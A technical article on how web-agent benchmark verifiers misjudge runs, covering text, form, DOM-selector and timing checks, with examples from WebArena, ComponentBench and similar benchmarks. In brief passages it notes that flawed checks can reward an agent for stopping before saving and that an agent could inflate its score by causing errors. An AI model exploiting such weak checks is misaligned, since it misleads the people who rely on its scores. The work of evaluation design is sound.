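The shop's text check reads the displayed text of the page where the agent stops and looks for "12 Elm Street". Suppose the shop also displays "Address saved" above the address book after a successful save. An author could check for either. The table compares the two checks, using plain substring matching on the page's `innerText`.

| What the agent does | "12 Elm Street" | "Address saved" | Correct verdict |
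|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Opens the address book and stops | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Saves 21 Elm Street as the default | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Saves 112 Elm Street as the default | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Saves 12 Elm Street but leaves the default box empty | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Types 12 Elm Street but never presses Save | Fail | Fail | Fail |
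| Searches the shop for "12 Elm Street" and stops | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default, then opens the home page | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each check gets four of the eight cases wrong. The message appears after any successful save, whichever address the agent saved. The search case passes the street check because the results page displays 'No results for "12 Elm Street"'. It correctly fails the agent that never presses Save, but only because `innerText` leaves out the contents of text boxes. If the form showed a preview of the delivery label, the unsaved address would pass.

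Requiring both texts reduces the number of wrong verdicts to three, and matching at word boundaries reduces it to two by also rejecting 112 Elm Street. The check still rejects the agent that saved the address and then went to the home page, and still passes the agent that left the default box empty.

The verifier can avoid the false rejection by opening the address book after the run and looking only for the street, since the "Address saved" message will probably have disappeared by then. Reloading the page also helps if the shop displayed that message before the server rejected the change. But the address book may still list both 12 Elm Street and 8 Oak Road, with the word "Default" beside one of them. The verifier has to read each address card separately to tell which one is the default.

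## Form and control checks

A text check misses what an agent has typed into a text box, because `innerText` leaves it out. A form check reads form controls such as text boxes, checkboxes, drop-down lists and sliders. For the delivery address, it passes a run if the street box holds "12 Elm Street" and the default checkbox is ticked. This shows what the agent entered, but not whether the shop accepted it.

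### Current values and original values

Suppose the agent edits the old address instead of adding a new one. The HTML for the street box is `<input name="street" value="8 Oak Road">`, and the agent replaces the text with "12 Elm Street". A program can then look up the street in several ways.

| What the program reads | Result |
|---|---|
| `box.value` | 12 Elm Street |
| `box.defaultValue` | 8 Oak Road |
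| `box.getAttribute('value')` | 8 Oak Road |
| The page's HTML, saved as text | 8 Oak Road |
| The selector `input[value="12 Elm Street"]` | No match |

Archibald explains in *HTML attributes vs DOM properties* that the `value` attribute sets a text box's starting text, such as "8 Oak Road", while the `value` property gives the current text. The property copies the attribute until somebody edits the box. After an edit, the browser keeps a separate internal value and ignores the attribute. Resetting the form discards the internal value, so the box goes back to "8 Oak Road".

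Someone writing a verifier can easily miss the difference between a field's value attribute and its value property, because the two match on an untouched page and the element panel in a browser's developer tools displays only attributes. A verifier that reads the attribute will then reject every run in which the agent typed the right street.

Checkboxes likewise have a `checked` attribute for the starting state and a `checked` property for the current one. A checkbox's `value` is the text the form sends if the box is ticked. It is "on" by default and stays the same when the user unticks the box, so a check that `value` is "on" can pass whatever the agent does.

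A drop-down list may have the value "GB" when the user sees "United Kingdom". If the list allows several choices, `value` returns only the first selected option's value, so the verifier has to check all the selected options to detect an extra one.

A user can type something into a form control without changing its value. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the HTML standard, gives the example of a user who enters "three" in a number field. If the field was empty before, a verifier that reads `value` will still find it empty, but `validity.badInput` will be true.

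The `validity.valid` property shows whether an entry meets the page's rules, such as a required postcode. It doesn't show whether the entry is what the user wanted. If the user asked for 12 Elm Street, 21 Elm Street could be just as valid. The `checkValidity()` method gives a similar result, but it fires an event when a control fails. The page's scripts may react to that event, so reading the property is safer for a verifier that shouldn't change the page.

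Many sites also build their own controls. A switch made from a plain `<div>` has no `checked` property, but it may have ARIA attributes, which describe controls to screen readers and similar software. `aria-checked="true"` means the switch is on, and `aria-selected="true"` marks a selected option in a list. The site's scripts have to keep these attributes up to date, because the browser doesn't compare them with the component's real state. A switch that changes colour but keeps `aria-checked="false"` will cause a false rejection. Some lists set `aria-selected="true"` on an option that the user has reached with the arrow keys but not yet chosen, which can cause a false pass.

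### Controls with more than one value

A modern form control can display one value, hold a second in its component state (the data its script stores) and submit a third. The table gives invented examples from the shop.

| Control | What the user sees | What the component holds | What the form submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 04/06/2027 | Midnight on 4 June, British time | 2027-06-03 |
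| Country search box | "United Kingdom", typed but not chosen from the list | No country | An empty country |
| Phone number | 020 7946 0958 | Country GB, number 2079460958 | +442079460958 |

The page submits the wrong delivery date because British summer time is an hour ahead of UTC, the international reference time. Midnight on 4 June in Britain is 23:00 on 3 June in UTC, so a script that converts the time to UTC and keeps only the date will submit 3 June. A verifier that reads the date box will pass the run. The agent chose the right day, so the benchmark's author should repair the page.

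Agents more often go wrong with the country search box. Typed text looks right, but the component accepts only an option picked from the list. A check on the text in the box will pass an agent that typed the country without selecting it.

The text in a box can also differ from the component state because of when events fire. Browsers fire a `change` event as soon as a user picks an option from a drop-down list, but for a text box they wait until the user leaves the box. A component that updates on this event will still hold the old street if the agent types the new one but doesn't leave the box. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, observed this difference in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, where a script on the page listens for the event. Before submission, the script had detected the edit in all four runs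 that changed a drop-down list, but in none of the eight that changed a text box or a box linking to another record. An agent that sets a box's value with JavaScript may not fire any event.

A verifier can run `new FormData(form)` to list the names and values that the browser would submit. The list includes changes that the page's scripts make just before sending, but it leaves out any control without a name. Many date pickers therefore have an unnamed box for the user and a hidden, named one for the form. Some sites don't use the browser's form submission, and then only the outgoing request shows what the page sent.

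### Dates, phone numbers and masked inputs

The browser's built-in date control displays dates in the user's local format, but its `value` always has the form 2027-06-04, so a verifier can compare it directly. If the user has filled in only the day and month, the value is empty, as it is when the control is blank. Custom date pickers often use an ordinary text box, so the verifier needs to know whether the site puts the day or the month first.

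A verifier that compares phone numbers needs the country as well as the digits. "020 7946 0958" and "+44 20 7946 0958" are the same London number, but to match them the verifier has to remove the spaces and replace the leading 0 with +44, which is correct only for a British number. People also write "+44 (0)20 7946 0958", and removing the punctuation from that leaves an extra zero. If the site has a separate list for the country code, the verifier must read both the list and the number field.

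A masked input adds fixed characters as the user types, such as the slashes in a date. Its `value` may include those characters, and an unfinished entry may contain placeholders, as in "04/06/____". A mask can also alter what the agent enters. If a box already contains "+44" and accepts ten more digits, an agent that types the full number, including +44, may end up with "+44 4420 794609". This has the right length and would satisfy the page's rules, but it is the wrong number. A verifier should therefore normalise the whole number and compare it with the expected one, not just check that it is valid.

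Browsers can slightly change even plain text entered in a form. According to WHATWG, a browser may remove spaces around an email address, and it sends each line break in a multi-line box as two characters, although scripts see one. An exact comparison between the user's delivery instructions and the submitted text could fail because of the line breaks alone.

### Drafts and committed state

Whatever a control contains is a draft until the application accepts it. In an ordinary HTML form, pressing Save starts four steps:

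1. The browser checks the entries against the page's rules and stops if any of them fails.
2. It fires a `submit` event, which the page's scripts can cancel.
3. It collects the names and values from the controls.
4. It sends them to the server.

A click on Save doesn't prove that anything was saved, because the server can still reject the data. Pressing Enter in a text box can also submit the form, so a verifier that searches the agent's actions for a click on Save would reject a run that submitted the form with Enter.

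The next table shows the results of the form check on the page where the agent stops. The check fails if that page has no street box.

| What the agent does | What the check finds | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default | No form, because the shop has returned to the address book | Fail | Pass |
| Fills in the form correctly but never presses Save | 12 Elm Street and a tick | Pass | Fail |
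| Presses Save but has left out the postcode | 12 Elm Street and a tick | Pass | Fail |
| Types 21 Elm Street but never presses Save | The wrong street | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the address book and stops | No form | Fail | Fail |
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default, then opens it for editing | 12 Elm Street and a tick | Pass | Pass |

The check rejects the most obvious correct run and passes two runs that saved nothing. A shop that cleared the form after a successful save, without leaving the page, would cause the same false rejection. Training on this check would be harmful because it would reward an agent for stopping just before it pressed Save.

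The author can repair the check by having the verifier open the edit form for the default address after the run, in a new browser session logged in to the same account. The server fills in this form from its database, so the controls show saved values. The session should be new because browsers can restore unsaved entries after a reload, and some sites keep drafts in browser storage. The repaired check judges all six runs correctly.

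WorkArena's form verifier reads the saved record directly. Abrich tested it by taking correct runs and introducing mistakes, including forms that the agent filled in but never submitted. The verifier rejected 84 of the 93 altered runs. The other nine had skipped a field whose default value already matched the task, so the saved record was correct and the verifier was right to pass them. Abrich wrote the mistakes by hand after reading the verifier's code, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would miss real agents' mistakes.

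*Anchor* (2026), a study of agent verification, describes a run in which GPT-5.5 lost a draft sales order. The product row came up blank while the agent was creating the order. It suspected that the drop-down list had closed without selecting anything, but continued without checking whether the order had kept the customer, product, quantity and price. The verifier failed the run on several conditions, including the requirement that the sales order be confirmed.

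A success message is weaker evidence than the saved record. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests small applications that AI models build and then operate for a user. For some tasks it checks the saved record separately, because a success message shows only that the interface responded. A form that looks functional is even weaker evidence. Applications from Grok 4.6, the best model in the test, opened with the required inputs and actions in 491 of 500 tasks, but only 19.6% of the tasks passed every check after the user had submitted requests, revised them and come back later.

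Some tasks don't need a commit. For example, a user may ask an agent to fill in a form and leave it unsaved for review. *EgoUseBench* (2026) scores the website's final state and doesn't require a separate submit action. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) instructs a model judge not to treat a missing save as a failure unless the task explicitly asks for one. That rule suits a request to try out a layout, but most people who ask an agent to change their address expect the change to last. The task should state whether to save, as the address example does with "and save it".

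### How ComponentBench checks committed state

*ComponentBench* applies the distinction between draft and committed state to 2,910 short tasks. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 component types, from checkboxes and masked inputs to date pickers and text editors. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications, and Claude Code turned them into working pages, mostly with three popular component libraries. Each specification includes a success condition and a list of negative cases, which are almost correct states that the check must reject.

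A JavaScript checker on the page compares the component's live state with the success condition. The page shows a success banner only when the condition holds, so the banner doesn't help the agent find the answer. The test program uses the banner to detect that the agent has succeeded. An automated scan of all 2,910 pages also looks for leftover test attributes that might reveal the hidden target values.

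One task shows three similar small tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to show payments with the status "Late" and the currency "EUR", then press that table's Apply button. If *F*(*t*) is the set of filters that table *t* has applied, the success condition is:

*F*(Invoices) = {status: Late, currency: EUR}, *F*(Orders) = ∅ and *F*(Payouts) = ∅

Filters that the agent has selected but not applied don't belong to *F*. Simpler checks would let wrong runs through.

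| Lazy check | A wrong run that could pass |
|---|---|
| The page contains "Late" and "EUR" | The agent does nothing, and the words are already in the tables |
| Some table has both filters applied | The agent filters Payouts |
| The Invoices controls show "Late" and "EUR" | The agent never presses Apply |
| The controls are right and the agent has pressed an Apply button | The agent presses the one for Orders |
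| Invoices has both filters applied | The agent has also filtered Orders |
| Every row left in Invoices is late and in euros | The agent chooses the wrong currency and no rows are left |

The last check passes because a statement about every row is true when there are no rows. It would also pass if the agent set only the "Late" filter and all the late invoices happened to be in euros.

The banner appears as soon as the condition holds, so a run can succeed on a state the agent reached by chance. For example, an agent that drags a slider back and forth may pass through the right value before deciding where to stop. Requiring the agent to click Apply or Save makes this less likely, because it has to commit each attempt.

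A person carried out every task twice, and the researchers corrected tasks that were broken or didn't match their specifications. Two more people later completed a sample of 278 tasks and reported no faults. If the sample was random, this result is still consistent with a fault rate of up to about 1.1% (3 ÷ 278, at 95% confidence), or about 31 tasks in the full set. These trials mainly test whether correct runs pass, while the checks' ability to reject wrong runs depends on how well the negative cases cover the mistakes agents make.

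Agents make the mistakes that these checkers target. A program classified 8,864 failed runs from five models and attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation. When GPT-5.4 classified 2,752 failed runs from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it put 20% in that category. Both figures are rough, because the program bases its first guess on the component type and the other labels come from a language model. A check that read only the controls would have passed any of these runs in which the uncommitted values were correct.

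A form check can also mislead if it ignores extra selections. In one task, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" into a list of assigned roles. It dragged "Admin" by mistake, then added "Editor" without removing "Admin". The checker failed the run because it required the exact set of roles. A check that only looked for "Editor" would have passed the run, even though the agent had also assigned the administrator role.

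Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on the full set, 95.2%, using a tool that gave it access to the DOM. GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% when it received the accessibility tree along with a screenshot, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to click by coordinates. The pages and checkers were the same in both tests, so the drop came from how the agent saw and operated the page. Some ordinary controls were also hard for agents. On average, they passed 53.1% of the tasks with built-in drop-down lists, though these tasks took a person fewer than two steps.

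*ComponentBench* can check component state because its researchers control the code of every page. On someone else's site, a verifier usually has to work from the DOM and the control values, and a check written for a drop-down list will break if the site replaces the list with a row of buttons. *WebPageBench* (2026), which can present the same task with different controls, avoids this problem by checking recorded events.

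## DOM checks and the choice of selector

A DOM check selects and tests particular elements on a page, so it can read each address card separately. The selector for the delivery address, `.address-card.is-default .street`, has to find the right element among many. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 1,135 elements per page in Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites.

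### From selector to verdict

A DOM check has three steps:

1. Run the selector to get a list of matching elements.
2. Decide whether the number of matches is acceptable.
3. Test the matching element or elements.

The table gives an example of each common test, with a wrong run that would pass it.

| Test | Success condition | A wrong run that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The address book has a default card | The agent does nothing, and 8 Oak Road is still the default |
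| Count | The address book has two cards | The agent adds some other address |
| Text | The first card's street is "12 Elm Street" | The first card isn't the default |
| Attribute | A card has `data-default="true"` | The default card still shows 8 Oak Road |
| Relation | "12 Elm Street" and "Default" are in the same card | The card shows 112 Elm Street |

People who write DOM checks often don't confirm that a selector matches only the intended element. The browser command `document.querySelector()` returns the first match in page order and doesn't indicate whether there are others, while `querySelectorAll()` returns them all. Selenium, a widely used browser-automation tool, also takes the first match by default. Zhang and colleagues found that the first match can be a hidden element when the visible one comes later in the page.

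An account has only one default address, so the verifier should require exactly one match. Two matches mean the selector is too broad or the page is in a state the author didn't expect. If a task allows several matches, the author must decide whether at least one or all of them must meet the condition. Requiring at least one can let an unwanted extra match through, and requiring all passes when there are no matches, as with the empty invoice table in *ComponentBench*.

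### The assumptions behind the forum-post check

WebArena's forum check tests whether the URL of the user's latest post contains `/f/nyc`. It then opens the post and looks for "a car in NYC" in the first `.submission__inner` element. Each step relies on an assumption that could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The latest post is the agent's answer to the task | The agent posts the question correctly, then posts something else in another forum | False rejection |
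| The post is new | A developer repeats the task without resetting the site, and the agent posts nothing | False pass |
| The evaluator can open the post | The server returns an error page | False rejection |
| The page has a `.submission__inner` element | An update to the forum software renames the class | False rejection |
| The first such element is the agent's post | A new layout puts a pinned announcement above it | False rejection |
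| The required words show that the post asks the question | The post says "I sold a car in NYC" | False pass |

Two other WebArena tasks ask the agent to upvote the newest post in a forum, but their evaluator checks the wrong post. According to *Incorrect Ground Truth URLs for Tasks #584, #407, and #408*, a bug report by the GitHub user Lh-Ty, it checks a fixed post that seems to have come from the "Hot" ranking instead of the "New" one. In the deep-learning forum, the checked post is about leaked Llama weights, although a post titled "Should I continue with this" is newer. The check therefore rejects an agent that upvotes the newest post and passes one that upvotes the top "Hot" post. Minghao Chen, a researcher who maintains a corrected copy of WebArena, lists the same mistake in notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

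Lh-Ty and Chen also agree that the check for a new forum called Karaoke opens the forum's main page instead of its edit page, so even a correct selector can't find a field on the edit form.

ServiceNow's *Evaluation* calls DOM-based checks fragile, and WebArena-Verified replaces them with checks on network traffic. But in 2026, Chow and colleagues kept the original page-content checks for some tasks.

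### What breaks each kind of selector

The examples below show several ways to find the default address card.

| Selector uses | Example | Page change that breaks it | How it could find the wrong element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Id | `#address-17` | The site generates new ids | The id still belongs to the old address |
| Class | `.is-default` | A redesign renames the class | The shop uses the class for default payment cards too |
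| Position | `.address-card:nth-child(1)` | A new wrapper surrounds each card | The shop sorts the cards differently |
| Role and label | A region with the label "Default address" | Developers reword or translate the label | A pop-up has a region with the same label |
| Test attribute | `[data-testid="default-address"]` | Developers rename or remove the attribute | Developers copy it to every card |
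| Text | The card containing "Default" | The site appears in another language | Other cards have a "Make Default" button |

A selector that matches the wrong element is harder to notice than one that matches nothing. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) gives an example from Zoom's home page. In September 2022, the selector `#black-topbar > div > ul > li:nth-child(2) > a` matched a link to call a phone number. By January 2023, it matched the "Support" link instead, so a check that only tests whether the selector matches a link would pass both times.

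Kluge and Stocco tracked 933 elements on the home pages of 30 websites and compared versions four months apart, which gave 10,376 pairs of old and new elements. An XPath, which describes an element's route through the tree, stopped working in 26% of pairs. In 19%, neither the XPath nor the id worked. The `aria-label` attribute, which gives an element a label for screen readers, kept the same value in 82% of cases, but only 16% of elements had one. Home pages consist mostly of links, headings and menus, so the rates may differ for forms and tables.

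Zhang and colleagues studied complete test scripts, which find and operate one element after another. They turned Mind2Web recordings from 2023 into scripts, chose the longest script for each of 120 websites and ran it on the live site in late 2024. All 120 failed, and a poor choice of selector contributed to 99 of the failures. The researchers repaired every script, but 98 failed again about six months later. Minor page updates caused 50 of these new failures. The updates often changed or removed ids and `data-testid` attributes, which testers usually consider stable.

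These figures overstate the risk to a DOM check that uses only one or two selectors, because a script fails if any of its steps fails. If each selector independently had a 10% chance of breaking, a script with seven selectors would have a 52% chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁷).

In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) tested selectors separately from other causes of failure. They searched the test code of 359 open-source projects and found 9,572 places where a developer had changed a selector. For 580 of these changes, from four projects, they put the old selector back and ran the test on the updated application. The test failed in 449 cases (77%), with rates from 55% to 96% across the four projects. Developers had already decided to change these selectors, so 77% isn't the rate at which selectors in general break. The method also doesn't count old selectors that find the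 wrong element but let the test pass.

Benchmarks that host fixed copies of websites avoid most of these changes. Their selectors can still fail if an agent leaves the page in a state the selector's author never saw, such as an address book with no addresses.

Practitioners often rank selectors by how long they expect them to last. *Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a program that tries roles first, then test attributes, ids, labels, link addresses, classes and finally visible text. On a demonstration shop, the program found 14 of 17 elements but had to use a class for six of them. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, also prefers roles, data attributes and stable classes to positions.

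A verifier's author has to consider what a selector identifies as well as how long it will keep working. The id `#address-17` might work for years, but it identifies one saved address, which may stop being the default. For a task about the default address, `.is-default` selects by the property the user asked for, although a redesign is more likely to break it.

Some tools, such as Similo, repair broken selectors automatically. Similo records an element's tag, text, position and other properties, then selects the most similar element on the new page. Kluge and Stocco's improved version found 98.8% of the elements whose ids and XPaths had stopped working. But Similo always returns an element, which is risky in a verifier. If the agent has left the account without a default address, there is no default card, and Similo might return an ordinary card that shows 12 Elm Street, causing the check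 to pass falsely.

### Elements that a selector misses or finds twice

Even a correct selector can return the wrong number of elements because of how a site builds its pages.

| Page feature | What it is | What the selector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | A separate page embedded in the main one | Nothing inside the frame, if the verifier searches only the main page |
| Shadow DOM | A separate element tree inside a component | Nothing inside the component, if the verifier uses an ordinary `document.querySelector()` |
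| Virtual list | A list that keeps only the rows near the visible area in the DOM | Perhaps 20 rows out of 500 |
| Hidden template | A blank card that a script copies for each new address | An extra card, often before the real ones |
| Duplicate mobile layout | A second copy of the content for narrow screens | Two cards for one address |
| Canvas | An area where a script draws an image | No elements for the things in the image |

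To check an element inside a frame, the verifier has to switch to the embedded page before running the selector. The browser prevents scripts on the main page from reading a frame from another site, but an automation tool that controls the whole browser can usually read it. A shadow DOM can be "open", which lets the verifier search the component's tree separately, or "closed", which hides the tree from ordinary page scripts.

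In a virtual list, a row missing from the DOM may just be off-screen. The verifier can search for the item with the site's filter, or scroll through the list and record each row's id. The ids are needed because adding up the rows present at each stop would count some twice.

Filtering by visibility removes hidden templates and the unused layout. The author should also keep the browser's window size constant, because a narrow window could switch which layout is visible.

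Deeply nested shadow DOMs contributed to only 7 of the 120 failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, duplicate elements to 6 and complex frames to 2. They used a single wide window, so they wouldn't have seen problems that occur only in mobile layouts.

No selector can find the individual shapes in a canvas. *LiveEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark for websites that AI models build, includes a board game drawn on a canvas. Its evaluator can't check the pieces through the DOM, so it needs other evidence, such as a screenshot or the game's stored data.

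### Condition false, element not found and verifier error

A DOM check can fail to pass a run because the condition is false, the selector finds nothing, or the verifier cannot complete the check. Carelessly written code gives all three a score of 0.

WebArena's forum check reads a post's text from the `.submission__inner` element. If the page has no such element, `querySelector()` returns `null`, and reading `outerText` from `null` raises an error. If the evaluator catches the error and uses an empty string as the post's text, the search for "a car in NYC" fails, just as it would if the agent had written about something else. Anyone reading the score would blame the agent, even if the forum's developers had only renamed a class.

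In a deletion task, the same mistake can cause a false pass. WebArena has a task to "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke". A check that passes when it finds no reviews by Yoke would also pass on a login page or with a broken selector. The verifier should first confirm that the list of reviews has loaded. Whoever writes the check should also run the selector on the starting page, where it should find Yoke's reviews.

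The shop's address book needs the same care. Suppose it displays the number of saved addresses above the cards.

| What the verifier finds | Reason | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| One default card, showing 8 Oak Road | Condition false | Fail |
| Two address cards, neither marked as the default | Element not found | Fail, if the shop allows an account to have no default |
| "2 saved addresses" but no cards | Element not found | Error, because the card selector has probably broken |
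| A server error page | Verifier error | Error, then repeat the check |
| An invalid selector | Verifier error | Error, then repair the check |

Chundru's automation program also distinguishes between selectors that find nothing, timeouts, and data in the wrong format. It treats a missing element as a sign that the site has changed and uses a language model to generate a new selector. That makes sense for a program repeating a known procedure, but in a verifier, the element may be missing because the agent didn't do the task.

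A benchmark should count errors separately but not drop the affected runs. An agent could cause an error by logging out or deleting the account, and leaving out those runs would raise its success rate.

### The DOM check on the delivery address

An author in a hurry might write the shop's check as "the first row contains Elm Street", or `document.querySelector('.address-card').innerText.includes('Elm Street')` in code. Suppose the shop lists the oldest address first and lets users edit saved addresses. The table shows the results when the verifier opens the address book after each run.

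| What the agent does | First card | First-row check | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 12 Elm Street as the default | 8 Oak Road | Fail | Pass |
| Changes 8 Oak Road to 12 Elm Street and keeps it as the default | 12 Elm Street | Pass | Pass |
| Changes 8 Oak Road to 21 Elm Street | 21 Elm Street | Pass | Fail |
| Changes 8 Oak Road to 12 Elm Street but unticks the default box | 12 Elm Street | Pass | Fail |
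| Adds 12 Elm Street but leaves 8 Oak Road as the default | 8 Oak Road | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the address book and stops | 8 Oak Road | Fail | Fail |

The check gets three of the six cases wrong. If the shop started listing the newest address first, the check would correctly pass the first run but falsely pass the fifth.

A better check finds the default address wherever it is in the list:

1. Open `/account/addresses` in a new session for the same account.
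2. Confirm that the address book has loaded, and report an error if it hasn't.
3. Find all the visible address cards.
4. Keep only the cards with a badge whose whole text is "Default", so that a "Make Default" button doesn't count.
5. Require exactly one such card and exactly one street element inside it.
6. Normalise the street's text and compare all of it with "12 Elm Street".

If *C* is the set of visible cards and *D* = {*c* ∈ *C* : badge(*c*) = "Default"}, the success condition is:

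|*D*| = 1 and street(*d*) = "12 Elm Street", where *d* is the only card in *D*

This check gives the correct result for all six runs. In the fourth run, *D* is empty, and the verifier can report a fail instead of an error if the same badge selector found 8 Oak Road before the agent started. Two default cards should produce an error, because the shop allows only one. The verifier should rerun its selectors each time it reads the page, since a script may have replaced the card found earlier.

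## Re-running selectors and waiting on pages that change

The check on the default address card gives the right verdict only if the address book has finished changing when the verifier reads it. After an agent presses Save, the shop may redraw its cards several times within a few seconds. The verifier has to find the right card again after each redraw and decide which state of the page counts.

### Why a stored element goes stale

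When a program finds an element, the browser gives it a reference to that particular object in the DOM. Many sites use frameworks such as React, which update the page when the site's data changes. An update may replace an element with a new one that looks the same to a user, but the program's reference still points to the old element, which is no longer part of the page.

Suppose a verifier stores a reference to the default address card while it shows 8 Oak Road, and the shop then replaces it with a card for 12 Elm Street. In Selenium, the next attempt to read the stored card raises a `StaleElementReferenceException` because the element is no longer in the page's DOM. In JavaScript, reading `card.innerText` raises no error and still returns "8 Oak Road" from the removed card, so the check fails a correct run. The verifier can detect this by checking `card.isConnected`, which is false for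 an element outside the page.

Selenium's *Understanding Common Errors* also lists moving to another page and switching to another window or frame as causes of stale elements. It suggests either finding the element again before every use or storing the selector with the element so that the program can repeat the search. The element can still go stale in the microseconds between finding it and using it, but this is unlikely.

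Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation tool, by default searches for an element again each time a program acts on it. Its "locators" store instructions for finding an element, not the element found last time. Playwright's *Locators* gives the example of a program that hovers over a "Sign in" button and then clicks it. Playwright finds the button twice, so if the page redraws in between, it clicks the new one. Running the selector again at each check is called re-resolution.

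A reference can also remain valid after a redraw but point to different data, because some frameworks reuse existing elements. If the shop adds the new address at the top of the list, the framework may write "12 Elm Street" into the first card and move the other addresses down one card. The verifier's reference to the first card then leads to a different address than before.

### When the selector finds a different element

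Re-running a selector prevents stale reads, but two reads may still examine different elements. A selector for the first card returns whichever card is first at that moment. A selector for the default card may also return a new card after a save, which is what the delivery task needs.

The danger is greater when a verifier spreads one check over several reads. Suppose it first tests whether the first card has a "Default" badge and then reads the first card's street:

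1. The first card shows 8 Oak Road and has the badge, so the badge test passes.
2. The shop sorts the list again and moves 12 Elm Street, which isn't the default, to the top.
3. The verifier finds the first card again and reads "12 Elm Street", so the street test passes.

Both tests pass, although no card ever had both the badge and the right street. The verifier can avoid this by collecting every card's badge and street in a single JavaScript call. The page's own scripts can't run during that call, so all the values come from the same moment. Playwright's `evaluate_all` passes every matching element to one function on the page in this way.

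Playwright also raises an error if a locator for a single element matches more than one. Authors can turn this check off with `first`, `last` or `nth()`, but Playwright's documentation warns that these may point to a different element after the page changes. The check only covers the number of matches, so if the right card has disappeared and one wrong card fits the selector, Playwright will use the wrong card without raising an error.

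*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents restore missing features in web applications, then replays recorded browser actions to check whether the features work. The replay must find the same elements in different builds of an application. A text box with the id `:r3:` in one build might have the id `:r7:` in the next, so the recording describes it as the text box named "Card title". If the recorder can't find a description that fits only one element, it doesn't perform the action.

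A verifier can also record which item an element represents. If a user asks an agent to correct the street of a particular saved address, the verifier can save that address's id at the start and require the same id at the end. It shouldn't do this when the task is about the default delivery address, because the default may be a new address by the end.

### The wait-and-requery loop

Automation tools usually handle slow pages by repeating a check. Selenium calls this an explicit wait: a loop that polls the page until a condition becomes true, or gives a timeout error if it doesn't become true in time. A verifier's version has to turn the result into a verdict:

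```
function check(query, condition, interval, timeout):
    deadline = now() + timeout
    loop:
        try:
            elements = run query on the current page
            if condition(elements): return PASS
            result = FAIL
        on a temporary error:
            result = ERROR
        if now() >= deadline: return result
        wait for the shorter of interval and (deadline - now())
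```

The query runs inside the loop, so each pass finds the elements again. The condition receives the whole list of matches and can require exactly one. The variable `result` is `ERROR` if the page can't be read and `FAIL` if the condition is false.

Whoever writes the verifier has to decide which errors are temporary. A Selenium code example waits for up to 2 seconds, polls every 0.2 seconds and ignores the errors raised when an element doesn't exist yet or isn't ready for use. An invalid selector will never start working, so the verifier should report it immediately.

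Playwright's *Assertions* describes checks that find the element again and repeat the test for up to 5 seconds by default. Custom checks by default wait 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds between reads, then 1 second between all later reads. If each read takes no time, a 5-second window has eight reads, the last at 4.85 seconds. Playwright also has checks that read a value only once. Its documentation warns that these can make a test "flaky", meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the code.

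A verifier that polls is still deterministic in that it gives the same verdict for the same evidence, but the evidence depends on how quickly the site responds. Two agents could perform identical actions and get different verdicts because the server was busy during one run. If the verifier logs each read with a timestamp, a developer can at least see why the verdicts differ.

According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the tool waits to click an element until there is exactly one match and it is visible, enabled, not moving and not covered by another element. This helps a verifier that has to click "Edit" to open a form. But an address card can meet all these conditions while showing an address that the server hasn't accepted.

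### Four timing rules

The loop above returns a pass the first time the condition is true. That suits a software test that has to wait until the page is ready for the next step. A verifier's check is usually the last step, so a state that lasted half a second could make the whole run pass.

Let *p*(*t*) mean that the success condition is true at time *t*, and let the polling window run from the first read at time 0 to time *T*.

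| Rule | Condition for a pass | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One immediate read | *p*(0) | Rejects a success that takes time to appear |
| True at any time | *p*(*t*) for at least one *t* from 0 to *T* | Accepts a state that the page later reverses |
| True at the end | *p*(*T*) | Depends on the page having finished by *T* |
| True continuously | *p*(*t*) throughout some period of length *d* within the window | Rejects a success that appears less than *d* before the end |

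The any-time rule passes every run that any of the other three would pass, so it has the fewest false rejections and the most false passes.

A polling verifier can only approximate the any-time and continuous rules, because it misses any state that begins and ends between reads. If a state lasts *L* seconds and reads are *i* seconds apart, with *L* < *i*, the chance of catching it is *L*/*i* when the timing is random. A verifier that reads once a second would catch a 0.3-second message 30% of the time. It could also miss a brief interruption to a condition that is supposed to hold continuously. A `MutationObserver`, a browser feature that reports changes to the element tree, avoids these gaps for anything reflected in the DOM.

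*WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for web pages that AI models write, logs changes to the DOM while an agent operates the page, waits for a set delay and then takes a final reading. A condition marked `[CHANGE]` must be true at some point in the record, while one marked `[AFTER]` must be true in the final stable state. GPT-5-mini judges the conditions, so the complete evaluator isn't deterministic, but a fixed program could follow the same timing rules.

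One *WebRISE* task requires a feed to show a loading placeholder when the user scrolls to the bottom. The placeholder should disappear once the new posts arrive, so only `[CHANGE]` can test for it. In another task, the agent hides a layer in an image editor. One faulty page left the layer visible on the canvas and gave only a weak or brief sign in its list that the layer was hidden. An any-time rule could accept that brief sign, even though the user wanted the layer to stay hidden.

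Despite its name, `[CHANGE]` also counts the page's initial state, so a status that was already "Saved" before the agent began would satisfy it. An author who wants evidence of a change must also require the condition to be false at the start.

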